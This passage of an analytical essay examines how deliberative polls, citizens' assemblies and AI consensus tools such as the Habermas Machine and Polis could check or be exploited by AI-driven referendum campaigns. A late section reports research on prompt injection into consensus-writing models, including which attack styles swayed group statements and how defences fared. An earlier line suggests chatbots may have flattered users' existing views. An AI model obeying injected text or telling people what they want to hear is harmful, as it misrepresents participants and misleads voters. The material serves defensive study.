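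About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On the 0 to 10 scale, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for the general policy questions and 1.30 points for the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction, so they cannot be compared directly with the persuasion effects measured in other experiments.

Across the proposals, the average changes after talking to AI were positively correlated with the changes in the deliberative polls. The correlation was statistically significant for both the general policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). It was not significant in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so chatting with an AI system about something else does not explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others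 on most measures of conversation quality.

The AI conversations did not bring people closer together. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls, but there was no detectable change after the AI conversations (an increase of 0.03 points). The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points on both sets of questions, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which strangers with opposing views are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

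### Why a matching direction is not enough

DeliberationBench gives some reassurance about popular chatbots in their default state in 2025, but much less about a model that a campaign has instructed to win votes. Even for the default models, a correlation across dozens of proposals does not rule out a shift in the wrong direction on the one proposal on the ballot.

A deeper limit is that a vote can match the result of a deliberative poll and still be manipulated. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. Suppose that honest deliberation would raise support for the AI-run agencies from 46% to 52%, and that a campaign of forged recordings also raises it to 52%. The campaign's majority is still manipulated approval, because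 voters never had the deliberation that would have given them good reasons for it, and they would reject the use of forgeries in its place.

A model and a briefing can also move people in the same direction because the model's training texts and the experts who wrote the briefing share a bias. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, since the model might supply a relevant fact that the briefing left out. The researchers therefore do not want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern and recommend separate tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents opposing views fairly.

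### Who controls the briefing and the agenda

The gap test is trustworthy only if the people who run the deliberation are. In *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, Odonkhuu (2017), a law professor, objected that the ruling party had chosen all the themes and appointed every member of the council in charge. He wrote that the briefing gave five pages to a proposed State Control Organization and only one or two to each of the other issues. He also quoted questions he considered leading.

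Fishkin and Zandanshatar, who were both involved in the process, replied that two of the quoted questions did not appear in the questionnaire and that the third was balanced when read in full. They added that the briefing set out the arguments for and against each of the 18 proposals side by side. They did not address the appointment of the council, but choosing the organisers evidently did not guarantee the ruling party the outcome it wanted. The party was the main supporter of electing the president indirectly, and participants rejected the idea, with support at 36% before deliberation and 33% after it.

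Odonkhuu reports that the politicians drafting Mongolia's amendments used favourable answers to general questions about accountability in the first poll to justify the State Control Organization. A poll on a referendum leaves less room for this, because its survey can repeat the ballot question word for word. Mongolia's second poll, in 2023, drew its agenda from a wider range of suggestions, about 600 from experts and 500 from the public and civil society, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*.

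Even honest organisers have to judge what counts as balanced. In Dallas, opinion moved to the left on four of the five issue areas and to the right on the economy. That mixture counts against a simple partisan slant, but it doesn't show that the briefing on any one issue was fair. A stronger check would be to let the yes and no campaigns each write their own side of the briefing and choose their own experts. Two teams could also run separate polls with different briefings. If both found the same gap, the briefing would be a less likely cause.

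### Whether a sample can consent for everyone

The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that if participants change their minds, many people outside the deliberation will disagree with the result and will not feel represented by it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* offers three replies. The result estimates what everyone, including those who stayed at home, would think under good conditions. Media coverage can carry the participants' reasons to the wider public. Online tools might eventually let very large numbers of people deliberate for themselves.

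A deliberative poll estimates what the public would say after deliberating, but consent requires people to say it themselves. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, support in a deliberative poll rose from 57% to 73%, but voters rejected the proposal a few weeks later by 55% to 45%, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Treating the sample's verdict as consent would have abolished the monarchy against the votes of a majority. Even the poll's first survey was 12 points above the yes vote, which suggests that the sample differed from the electorate or that opinion shifted late in the campaign.

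The gap test requires less than this, since it uses the sample's opinion as evidence about a vote and leaves the decision with the voters. The decision has to stay with them even when the sample turns against a proposal. If 46% support in the sample after deliberation automatically cancelled a referendum, a few hundred people would overrule millions, and a biased briefing could cause a false rejection. A large gap better justifies publishing the participants' reasons, correcting false claims or allowing more time before the vote.

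### Participants who arrive already influenced

People selected for a deliberative poll will have seen the same AI messages as everyone else. The first survey is supposed to include the campaign's effect. But if false beliefs persist through the weekend of deliberation, the majority afterward will be close to the majority before, and the comparison will not detect the manipulation.

Participants do get chances to shed such beliefs, since they can consult fact-checkers, hear competing experts and talk with people who have heard other things. In Dallas, participants who began at the extremes moved towards the other side on all 26 of the polarised proposals, so strong initial views did not prevent change. But misinformation often keeps some influence after a correction, as *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* acknowledges. Fact-checkers can also address only the claims that somebody raises,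 and a claim that the whole group believes may never come up.

If organisers also measured opinion before the campaign began, they could compare support before the campaign, before discussion and after discussion. Support of 46%, 51% and then 46% would suggest that the campaign's gains disappeared after discussion. Support of 46%, 51% and then 51% could mean either that the campaign's arguments were good or that people still believed its false claims. Questions about specific facts could help to distinguish between these explanations.

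The small sample is also a tempting target. A campaign that might need millions of messages to move 5% of a national electorate would need to persuade only 25 people to move 5% of a sample of 500. Organisers would have to keep participants' names secret until the event and decide whether they may consult chatbots during it. The Dallas and Mongolian polls took place before campaigns could use conversational AI on this scale, so their results cannot show how much a weekend of discussion would reduce the effect of an AI campaign.

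## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly ends in recommendations, so it can improve a proposal, while a deliberative poll can only show what people think of one after considering it. Most assemblies have 50 to 150 members, who often meet over several weekends, which gives them time to draft a ballot question or find the gaps in a proposed law. Because this lets a very small group shape what millions of people vote on, it matters a great deal how members are selected and who can influence them.

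### From invitation to lottery

Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A computer program then draws the assembly from the pool at random, subject to quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person assembly that must include between 19 and 21 women. Quotas correct known biases in the pool, which tends to contain too many graduates. They also help because a plain lottery can miss part of the population by chance, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out. Without quotas, a group that makes up 3% of the population would have no member in about 40% of 30-person assemblies.

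Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 240 of 400 volunteers are graduates, and the quotas reserve 16 of 40 seats for graduates. Each graduate then has a 6.7% chance of a seat, and everyone else has a 15% chance. Some inequality is unavoidable, but older selection programs made it much worse than necessary. They picked members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota problem later, without controlling the resulting probabilities. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, 1,727 people competed for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest had at most a 0.03% chance.

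The replacement, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are far too many possible assemblies to list, so the program starts with a few that satisfy the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds whichever new assembly would improve fairness most, and stops when no addition would help. In the pool of 1,727, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

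LEXIMIN's concern for people with low chances created a new weakness. Volunteers report their own traits, and someone who guesses which traits the pool lacks can claim to have them. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that this can raise a liar's chance of selection all the way to 100%. Their alternative, GOLDILOCKS, chooses the selection probabilities $\pi$ that minimise

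$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{\mathrm{avg}(\pi)} + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{avg}(\pi)}{\min(\pi)}.$$

The first term grows when anyone's chance is far above average, the second grows when anyone's chance is far below average, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. On data from real assemblies, GOLDILOCKS was nearly as fair as LEXIMIN and nearly as resistant to manipulation as the most resistant method.

A simpler idea is to give every assembly that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. In principle, organisers could draw whole assemblies at random until one met the quotas, but this would take far too long. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found a faster way to get the same result, which worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, no other method is better at limiting what people can gain by lying. The outcome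 is also as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. However, individuals' chances of selection are somewhat less equal than under LEXIMIN.

### Who volunteers

No algorithm can select people who never volunteered, and quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure. Even then, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee enough young women. Unrepresentative opinions are a bigger problem. According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, the Irish and French assemblies did not record members' attitudes at the start, so nobody can check whether their members began with typical views. The same paper cites an analysis of the Irish assemblies, which found that participants tend to be more politically engaged or more dissatisfied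 with government policy.

Small differences in willingness to volunteer can reverse a majority. In the running example, 46% of voters would support AI-run agencies before any campaign. If 4% of supporters and 3% of opponents accept an invitation, the pool will be 53% in favour. Such a difference is plausible, particularly if the assembly uses AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. AI sceptics were the most reluctant. Organisers could ask volunteers for their view of the proposal and set a quota for it, but they could not check the answers against official records, as they can with age.

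### How often a small assembly gets it wrong by chance

Even a perfectly unbiased lottery can produce a misleading majority. If each of 100 members independently has a 46% chance of supporting the proposal, the probability that at least 51 of them do is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.46^{k}\,0.54^{100-k} \approx 0.18.$$

The assembly would therefore have about an 18% chance of backing a proposal that most of the public opposes. The table also gives the probability that the assembly backs the proposal when support is 55%, and when it is 51%, as it would be if some influence raised every member's chance of supporting it by 5 points.

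| Assembly and rule | 46% support | 51% support | 55% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members, simple majority | 18% | 54% | 82% |
| 500 members, simple majority | 3% | 66% | 99% |
| 100 members, two-thirds majority | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1% |

Making the assembly larger reduces the risk of an unrepresentative draw but does not protect against an influence that reaches all its members. With 500 members, a 5-point shift in opinion toward yes raises the probability of a yes majority from 3% to 66%, because a large assembly reflects the distorted opinion more accurately than a small one.

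A two-thirds rule almost eliminates false majorities, but it would also reject a proposal with 55% support about 99 times in 100. Even a proposal with 60% support would pass only about 9% of the time. That may be acceptable if the assembly only recommends for or against a transfer of power, since voters can still consider a proposal it doesn't endorse. If the vote can't be held without the assembly's approval, the rule would block many proposals that most people support.

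These calculations assume that members are independent and their opinions are fixed. Quotas on traits correlated with opinion reduce the role of chance somewhat, but discussion increases it by making members' views less independent.

### Influence before and after the draw

Before the lottery, a campaign does not know whom to target. Ireland has about 3.4 million registered voters, so each has roughly a 1 in 35,000 chance of getting one of the 99 seats in an assembly like those it has held. A campaign that secretly won over 10,000 voters in advance would have reached an average of 0.3 future members. Targeting becomes easier once people volunteer. The largest pool that Flanigan and colleagues studied had 1,727 volunteers, about 16 for each seat, so someone who obtained the list could have reached every future member by targeting everyone on it. The list of volunteers therefore needs as much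 protection as the list of members.

After the draw, an assembly is an even smaller target than the sample in a deliberative poll, since changing the votes of five members out of 100 can turn a 46 to 54 defeat into a 51 to 49 win. But organisers can protect 100 people in ways they can't protect an electorate. They can withhold names until the assembly ends, require members to report approaches from campaigners and bring them together in one place. A deliberative poll needs this protection only for a weekend. Members of a longer assembly are harder to protect because they go home between sessions, where they talk to their families and use their phones.

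Organisers have easier ways to influence members. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* recounts that, for the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, the prime minister nominated the two co-chairs of the governance committee, and they appointed 13 of its other members. The committee set the agenda and procedures. Two of its seats rotated among the citizens, and three guarantors monitored impartiality, but a government seeking a standing power could fill most of such a committee with its supporters. They could then decide which objections members heard by choosing the witnesses and briefing papers. Facilitators can also steer a group through whom they call on next or how they summarise a discussion, particularly when members feel pressure to agree. To limit this influence, each side could choose its own experts, as in a deliberative poll, possibly including AI systems that argue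 against each other, and organisers could publish the briefing papers before the first session.

Members' own AI assistants are harder to supervise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that AI could coach participants individually before they meet, asking questions that help them clarify their views. This could help people who are less used to speaking in public. But if every member uses the same coach, its biases reach the whole assembly through private conversations where nobody else can object. The table shows this case as a uniform 5-point shift. Banning assistants would achieve little, since members can ask a chatbot about the briefing papers as soon as they get home. Organisers could instead offer several competing models and ask members to tell the group about any claim that changed their minds, so that witnesses can answer it.

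Organisers of the European Union's European Citizens' Panels have tested AI tools for summarising contributions, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite work by McKinney that lists eleven possible uses of AI, from helping to set the agenda to drafting consensus statements. Assemblies have also made recommendations about AI. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens completed three months of work on democratic resilience, including AI and the integrity of information, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to its *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel's role was advisory.

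### What an assembly could do in a ratification

An assembly's weakest role is to draft the question or the proposal. This takes the wording away from the government, which has the most to gain from a leading question. The French convention had six legal experts to turn its ideas into legal text, because the president had promised to pass them on "without filter".

An assembly can also advise voters. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of randomly selected voters spends four or five days questioning both campaigns and neutral experts about a ballot measure. It then writes a guide with its main factual findings and the best arguments on each side. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* pooled experiments on 13 such reviews, held between 2010 and 2018, in which 10,872 registered voters judged factual claims. Reading the guide improved their knowledge, and there was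 little sign that people accepted only the facts that suited their side. A guide could therefore plausibly counter false claims in an AI campaign, though only for voters who read it. Before relying on one, organisers would need to know how well a guide of a few pages works against a chatbot that makes dozens of claims in one conversation.

A stronger assembly could decide whether a vote may go ahead. In the running example, it might refuse until the government specified which decisions the AI-run agencies would make and how parliament could withdraw the power. An even stronger assembly could veto a proposal that voters had already approved. Each added power gives a campaign more reason to capture the assembly.

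The questions an assembly is given matter as well as its power. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. On this view, an assembly could decide which powers must stay with human officials, but engineers should determine whether a particular AI system is secure.

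### Ireland's record

Ireland has the longest record of holding referendums after assemblies. A Constitutional Convention, in which randomly chosen citizens sat alongside politicians, considered the proposals on marriage, the presidency and blasphemy. Assemblies of citizens considered the other proposals.

| Referendum | Proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62% |
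| May 2015 | Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 27% |
| May 2018 | Let parliament legislate for abortion | 66% |
| October 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | 65% |
| March 2024 | Widen the constitutional definition of family | 32% |
| March 2024 | Replace the clause on women's duties in the home | 26% |

The abortion referendum is the best-known success. The Eighth Amendment of 1983 had given Ireland's existing ban on abortion constitutional force by committing the state to defend "the right to life of the unborn". In April 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full, as The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reported. The members also voted 64% to 36% for access to abortion with "no restriction as to reasons", according to Irish Legal News' *Citizens’ Assembly backs liberalisation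 of abortion law*. They recommended a 12-week limit for unrestricted access, according to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions*. The referendum passed thirteen months later.

It is less clear how much difference the assembly made. A poll the month before it voted found that only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was. The assembly may have mattered most to politicians, who learned that ordinary people, after hearing the evidence, would support a more liberal law than many in parliament had expected to propose.

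The 2024 referendums followed an assembly on gender equality that reported in June 2021. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive to support" care within families. The Free Legal Advice Centres, a legal rights organisation, supported the family amendment but called the care wording "ineffective". Ministers confirmed the two votes in December 2023 and held them three months later. Polls suggested that both proposals would pass comfortably, but voters rejected each by more than two to one.

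Voters never saw the assembly's own wording, so nobody knows whether they would have approved it. The process was most vulnerable during the two years and nine months between the report and the ballot, when the government could rewrite the proposal and still present it as the assembly's idea. Recalling the members to approve or reject the final text would fix this. The results are also somewhat reassuring, because they show that an assembly's endorsement did not bind Irish voters, so anyone who captured an assembly would still have to win the referendum.

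The abortion assembly also had trouble with its membership. It had to replace 53 members over its lifetime, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members*. One was a man who had campaigned for abortion rights four years earlier, which the rules did not allow (Wexford Echo, 2016). In January 2018, after the abortion votes, seven improperly recruited members attended a session on how Ireland should run referendums. A recruiter for the polling company Red C had found all seven by phone through friends and family instead of knocking on doors, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens’ Assembly members not randomly recruited*. As a result, the majority view on four questions could not be determined, The Journal reported. RTÉ found that the recruiter was filling vacancies late and that the assembly had agreed to higher pay for the search. Drawing a list of reserves in the original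 lottery would have made that search unnecessary.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont's objection to deliberative polls, that participants who change their minds no longer represent everyone else, is stronger when an assembly has the power to decide. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving it that power would require everyone else to obey blindly. Citizens who did not take part and disagree with the outcome have no reason of their own to accept it, and they cannot assume that deliberating would have changed their minds. If an assembly backs the AI-run agencies by 60 to 40, an opponent at home cannot know which side she would have taken after deliberating. She also cannot vote the members out, as she could with politicians.

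Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, replies that citizens already defer to elected politicians without following most of their reasons. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she treats people chosen by lot as representatives too, whose claim to authority comes from everyone's equal chance of serving. But voters can remove a government they regret electing, and chances are equal only among people who volunteer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly on the speed of AI development. They argue that evaluators engaged by AI companies cannot reassure rival companies or governments, but that an assembly independent of both could. Trusting an assembly because it is independent is not entirely blind, but independence shows only that members had no improper motive, not that they were right.

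James Fishkin responds that voters should keep the decision and that the participants' reasons should be published. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a middle position, in which busy citizens use an assembly as a trusted guide. These replies justify an assembly that drafts or advises, but not one that gives final approval to a transfer of power, because that approval would bind people who were never asked.

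Evidence from Luxembourg suggests that public trust in citizens' assemblies might depend partly on whether people like the results. In *A foot in the door?*, Paulis, Vittori and colleagues (2026) surveyed people before and after a national climate assembly in 2022. Support for holding more assemblies rose among participants and, less strongly, among outsiders who had heard about the assembly. The effect was greatest among people who liked the results. Lafont's objection concerns people who did not like them, and trust that depends on approving of the results gives those people little reason to defer.

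An assembly that can stop a vote falls between these cases. Supporters of the proposal would have to accept a refusal they disagree with, but it would leave them under existing law rather than a new authority. If parliament or a public petition could bring the proposal back before a newly drawn assembly, the refusal would only delay their chance to decide. The essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published by Noema, likewise proposes combining a global assembly on AI with local referendums, given a few years to organise them.

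## How AI deliberation tools produce agreement, and how they can be manipulated

Few people can take part in a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll. AI-mediated deliberation could include many more, because software sorts opinions and drafts statements that most participants might accept. In the running example, a government could use such a tool to word the proposal for AI-run agencies, or to claim before the vote that the public had already agreed to it. Both uses give people a reason to manipulate the tool.

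### The Habermas Machine

A team led from Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write group statements, meaning texts that express what a group can agree on. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Participants never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a round that takes about 15 minutes:

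1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It uses a voting method in which near-identical drafts do not split the vote. It then repeats the process to produce a few more winners.
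5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the one that comes top.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account. Participants rank those too, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The mediators were amateurs, so the machine might not beat a professional. Its main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

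Deliberation also brought people closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Groups did seem to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI specifically.

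The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 people selected to match the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. Over three one-hour sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the assembly heard from no experts and the machine does not check facts, so a false belief that most of a group shares can end up in the statement the machine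 writes.

### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis handles much larger groups and informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes how participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and estimates the missing votes. It then places people on a map so that those who vote alike are close together, and groups them by their position.

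Polis gives high scores to statements that every group tends to support. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, publishes the formula. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agree with a statement and $V_g$ people in that group vote on it, the score is

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}.$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 make this estimate one half before anyone votes. The table applies the formula to an invented consultation on the AI-run agencies, with 78 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one.

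| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies should decide benefit claims without a human official | 75 | 1 | 79% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| People should be able to appeal to a human official | 55 | 13 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.490 |
| Parliament should be able to withdraw the power at any time | 71 | 10 | 84% | 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

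The statement about benefit claims has 79% support overall but a very low score, because the smaller group rejects it. The other two statements have almost the same score. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group, which would put the right of appeal (0.70) well ahead of parliament's power to withdraw (0.55). The drawback, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out, is that the least agreeable group determines the result, however small it is.

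The scores also depend on how the software groups people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that the software always divides participants into at least two groups, so people who mostly agree can still appear as opposing camps. When the researchers recalculated the number of groups, they got the same number as Polis in only 70 of 112 conversations. Anyone who plans to cite "agreement across groups" in a referendum campaign should first check that the agreement holds when people are grouped differently.

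### Several statements instead of one

A single statement cannot represent a deeply divided group well. Generative social choice, a method developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, produces a list of several statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method guarantees that the list represents people's free-form opinions proportionally. Roughly, if 100 people get a list of five statements, any 20 of them who share a view should find it represented. Opponents of the AI-run agencies would then have their own statement on the list, rather than a clause in a compromise.

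A mathematical guarantee of this kind depends on knowing how much each person would like each possible statement. When a language model estimates this from a short text, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates.

### AI representatives that deliberate for people

All of these tools require people to read, write and vote. Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues launched, lets an AI agent do this for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, can propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement and updates the result whenever anything changes. Users can correct their agent at any time, and a weekly email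 shows them one of its recent actions.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the language model's own view of the topic. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion their agent had written.

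Other researchers have measured how well AI can predict a person's choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on the policy preferences of Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. The models correctly predicted which of two proposals a participant would prefer about 70 to 77% of the time, and did better for people who were younger, liberal or university-educated. Uneven accuracy like this could reverse a vote. Suppose 46% of the public supports the AI-run agencies, and AI representatives vote correctly for 80% of supporters but only 70% of opponents. The recorded yes share is

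$$0.46 \times 80\% + 0.54 \times 30\% = 53\%,$$

and the proposal passes without anyone having interfered. AI representatives might help people follow a long consultation, but on these figures they should not cast votes in a ratification.

### Fake participants

One way to manipulate any of these tools is to add fake participants. One invented person in a Habermas Machine group of five supplies a fifth of the opinions. In Polis, fake accounts have the most influence if they join a small group, because the scoring rule is designed to protect minorities. Suppose 20 fake accounts join the consultation in the table and vote like the smaller group, except that they all agree that agencies should decide benefit claims without a human official. Estimated agreement in that group rises from 10% to 55%. The statement's score rises from 0.095 to 0.52, the highest of the three, although its overall support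 grows only from 79% to 83%.

Automated behaviour can help expose fake accounts on an ordinary consultation website. This clue does not work on a platform for AI representatives, because its honest participants are automated too.

### Proving that a participant is one real person

Organisers can keep out fake participants by checking everyone against the electoral roll, as polling stations do. A name and address are not enough, since campaigners can use real people's details, as the disputed comments to the Southern California air-quality regulator suggest. Organisers could post a code to each voter's registered address or require an official digital identity. But if they keep names alongside opinions, they hold a list of who thinks what about the government. People who fear such a list may stay away or write something safer than what they believe.

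Biometric checks work without a roll. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to stop anyone from registering twice. People without official documents can register this way, but everyone who is scanned has to trust whoever handles the scan, and they can't replace their irises if the data leaks.

Cryptography can reduce the amount of information that organisers need. An office checks a person's identity once and issues a digital credential tied to a secret number $s$, which stays on the person's phone. For a consultation with the label $c$, the phone calculates a pseudonym

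$$P = H(s, c),$$

where $H$ is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone also proves that $s$ belongs to a valid credential without revealing it. The same person always gets the same pseudonym within one consultation, so a second attempt to join is obvious. In another consultation they get an unrelated pseudonym, so organisers cannot combine their answers into a profile.

The issuing office and the organisers might still identify people by comparing login times or network addresses, and participants can reveal who they are in what they write. The system also excludes people who have no suitable phone or cannot prove their identity to the office. A credential shows only that an account belongs to a real person, who can still sell the account or paste in an opinion that a campaign's chatbot wrote.

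### Insincere opinions

Real participants can also manipulate a tool by lying about what they think. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, co-written by several of the Habermas Machine's developers, acknowledges that the system assumes participants are sincere and that people might learn to game it through repeated use. Using rankings limits how much people can gain by exaggerating. Someone could gain influence that way if the system added up how strongly people felt, but a ranking records only the order in which they prefer the statements.

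The critique stage may also be open to manipulation. Revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers justified, so a participant who faked strong dissent might change the text more than one who honestly expressed mild doubts. Nobody has yet measured how much influence a participant could gain this way.

### Text aimed at the model

A participant can also write text that the language model treats as an instruction instead of an opinion, which is called prompt injection. Voting on existing statements in Polis does not allow this, but any tool that feeds people's own words to a language model does. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection using opinions that people had written for the Habermas Machine. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis extends the same research from three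 language models to seven, so the two studies are not independent.

In the extended version, the researchers took opinions on 62 policy questions and replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. The attacks supported or criticised the policy, using various rhetorical strategies. A language model wrote a group statement with and without the attack, and a separate program classified each statement as for, against or unclear. The researchers kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the statement written without the attack matched the majority view.

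| Original statement | Direction of the attack | Share that moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | For the policy | 79% |
| Against the policy | For the policy | 58% |
| Unclear | Against the policy | 49% |
| For the policy | Against the policy | 35% |

Unclear statements, which tend to come from evenly divided groups, were the easiest to change. That is a problem for a referendum, because a tool is most likely to matter when opinion is close. Attacks that gave the model orders or told it that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented statistics or false claims of expert support. For nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the manifesto positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. The same technique could therefore help one side of a campaign more than the other.

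Gudiño-Rosero tested several defences on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without any defence, attacks changed the position of 57.9% of statements. A detector flagged more than 99% of the attacks and no genuine opinions, but deleting the flagged text reduced the rate only to 47.7%. Since almost none of the attack text was left, much of the remaining error must have come from the model's failure to reflect the balance of the genuine opinions. Converting each opinion into a position with a short list of reasons reduced the rate to 41.6%. Training the model to count the positions before writing produced the largest improvement, reducing the rate to 20.2%.

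The defences had a drawback, because even without an attack the protected system gave a different position from the original model in about 15% of cases. The earlier version of the study found that, when a group clearly leaned one way, most of the remaining errors were statements that became unclear rather than switched sides. Evenly divided groups were still hard to protect.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a full deliberation process, because the models were small and the experiments tested only the drafting of a statement. In the Habermas Machine, a hijacked draft would also have to win the simulated election and then a vote by people who know what they wrote. But the rates may understate the danger from attackers who adapt to the defences, since the attackers in the experiments did not. Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a detector is public, attackers can design text to get past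 it.

### What the models leave out

A tool can misrepresent people even when nobody attacks it. The Habermas Machine's simulated election can choose only from the drafts it receives. If all 16 drafts favour the AI-run agencies, the winner will too, however accurately the system predicts the rankings. Tessler and colleagues removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts varied.

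The predicted rankings can also be wrong, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English. One remedy it suggests is to show participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

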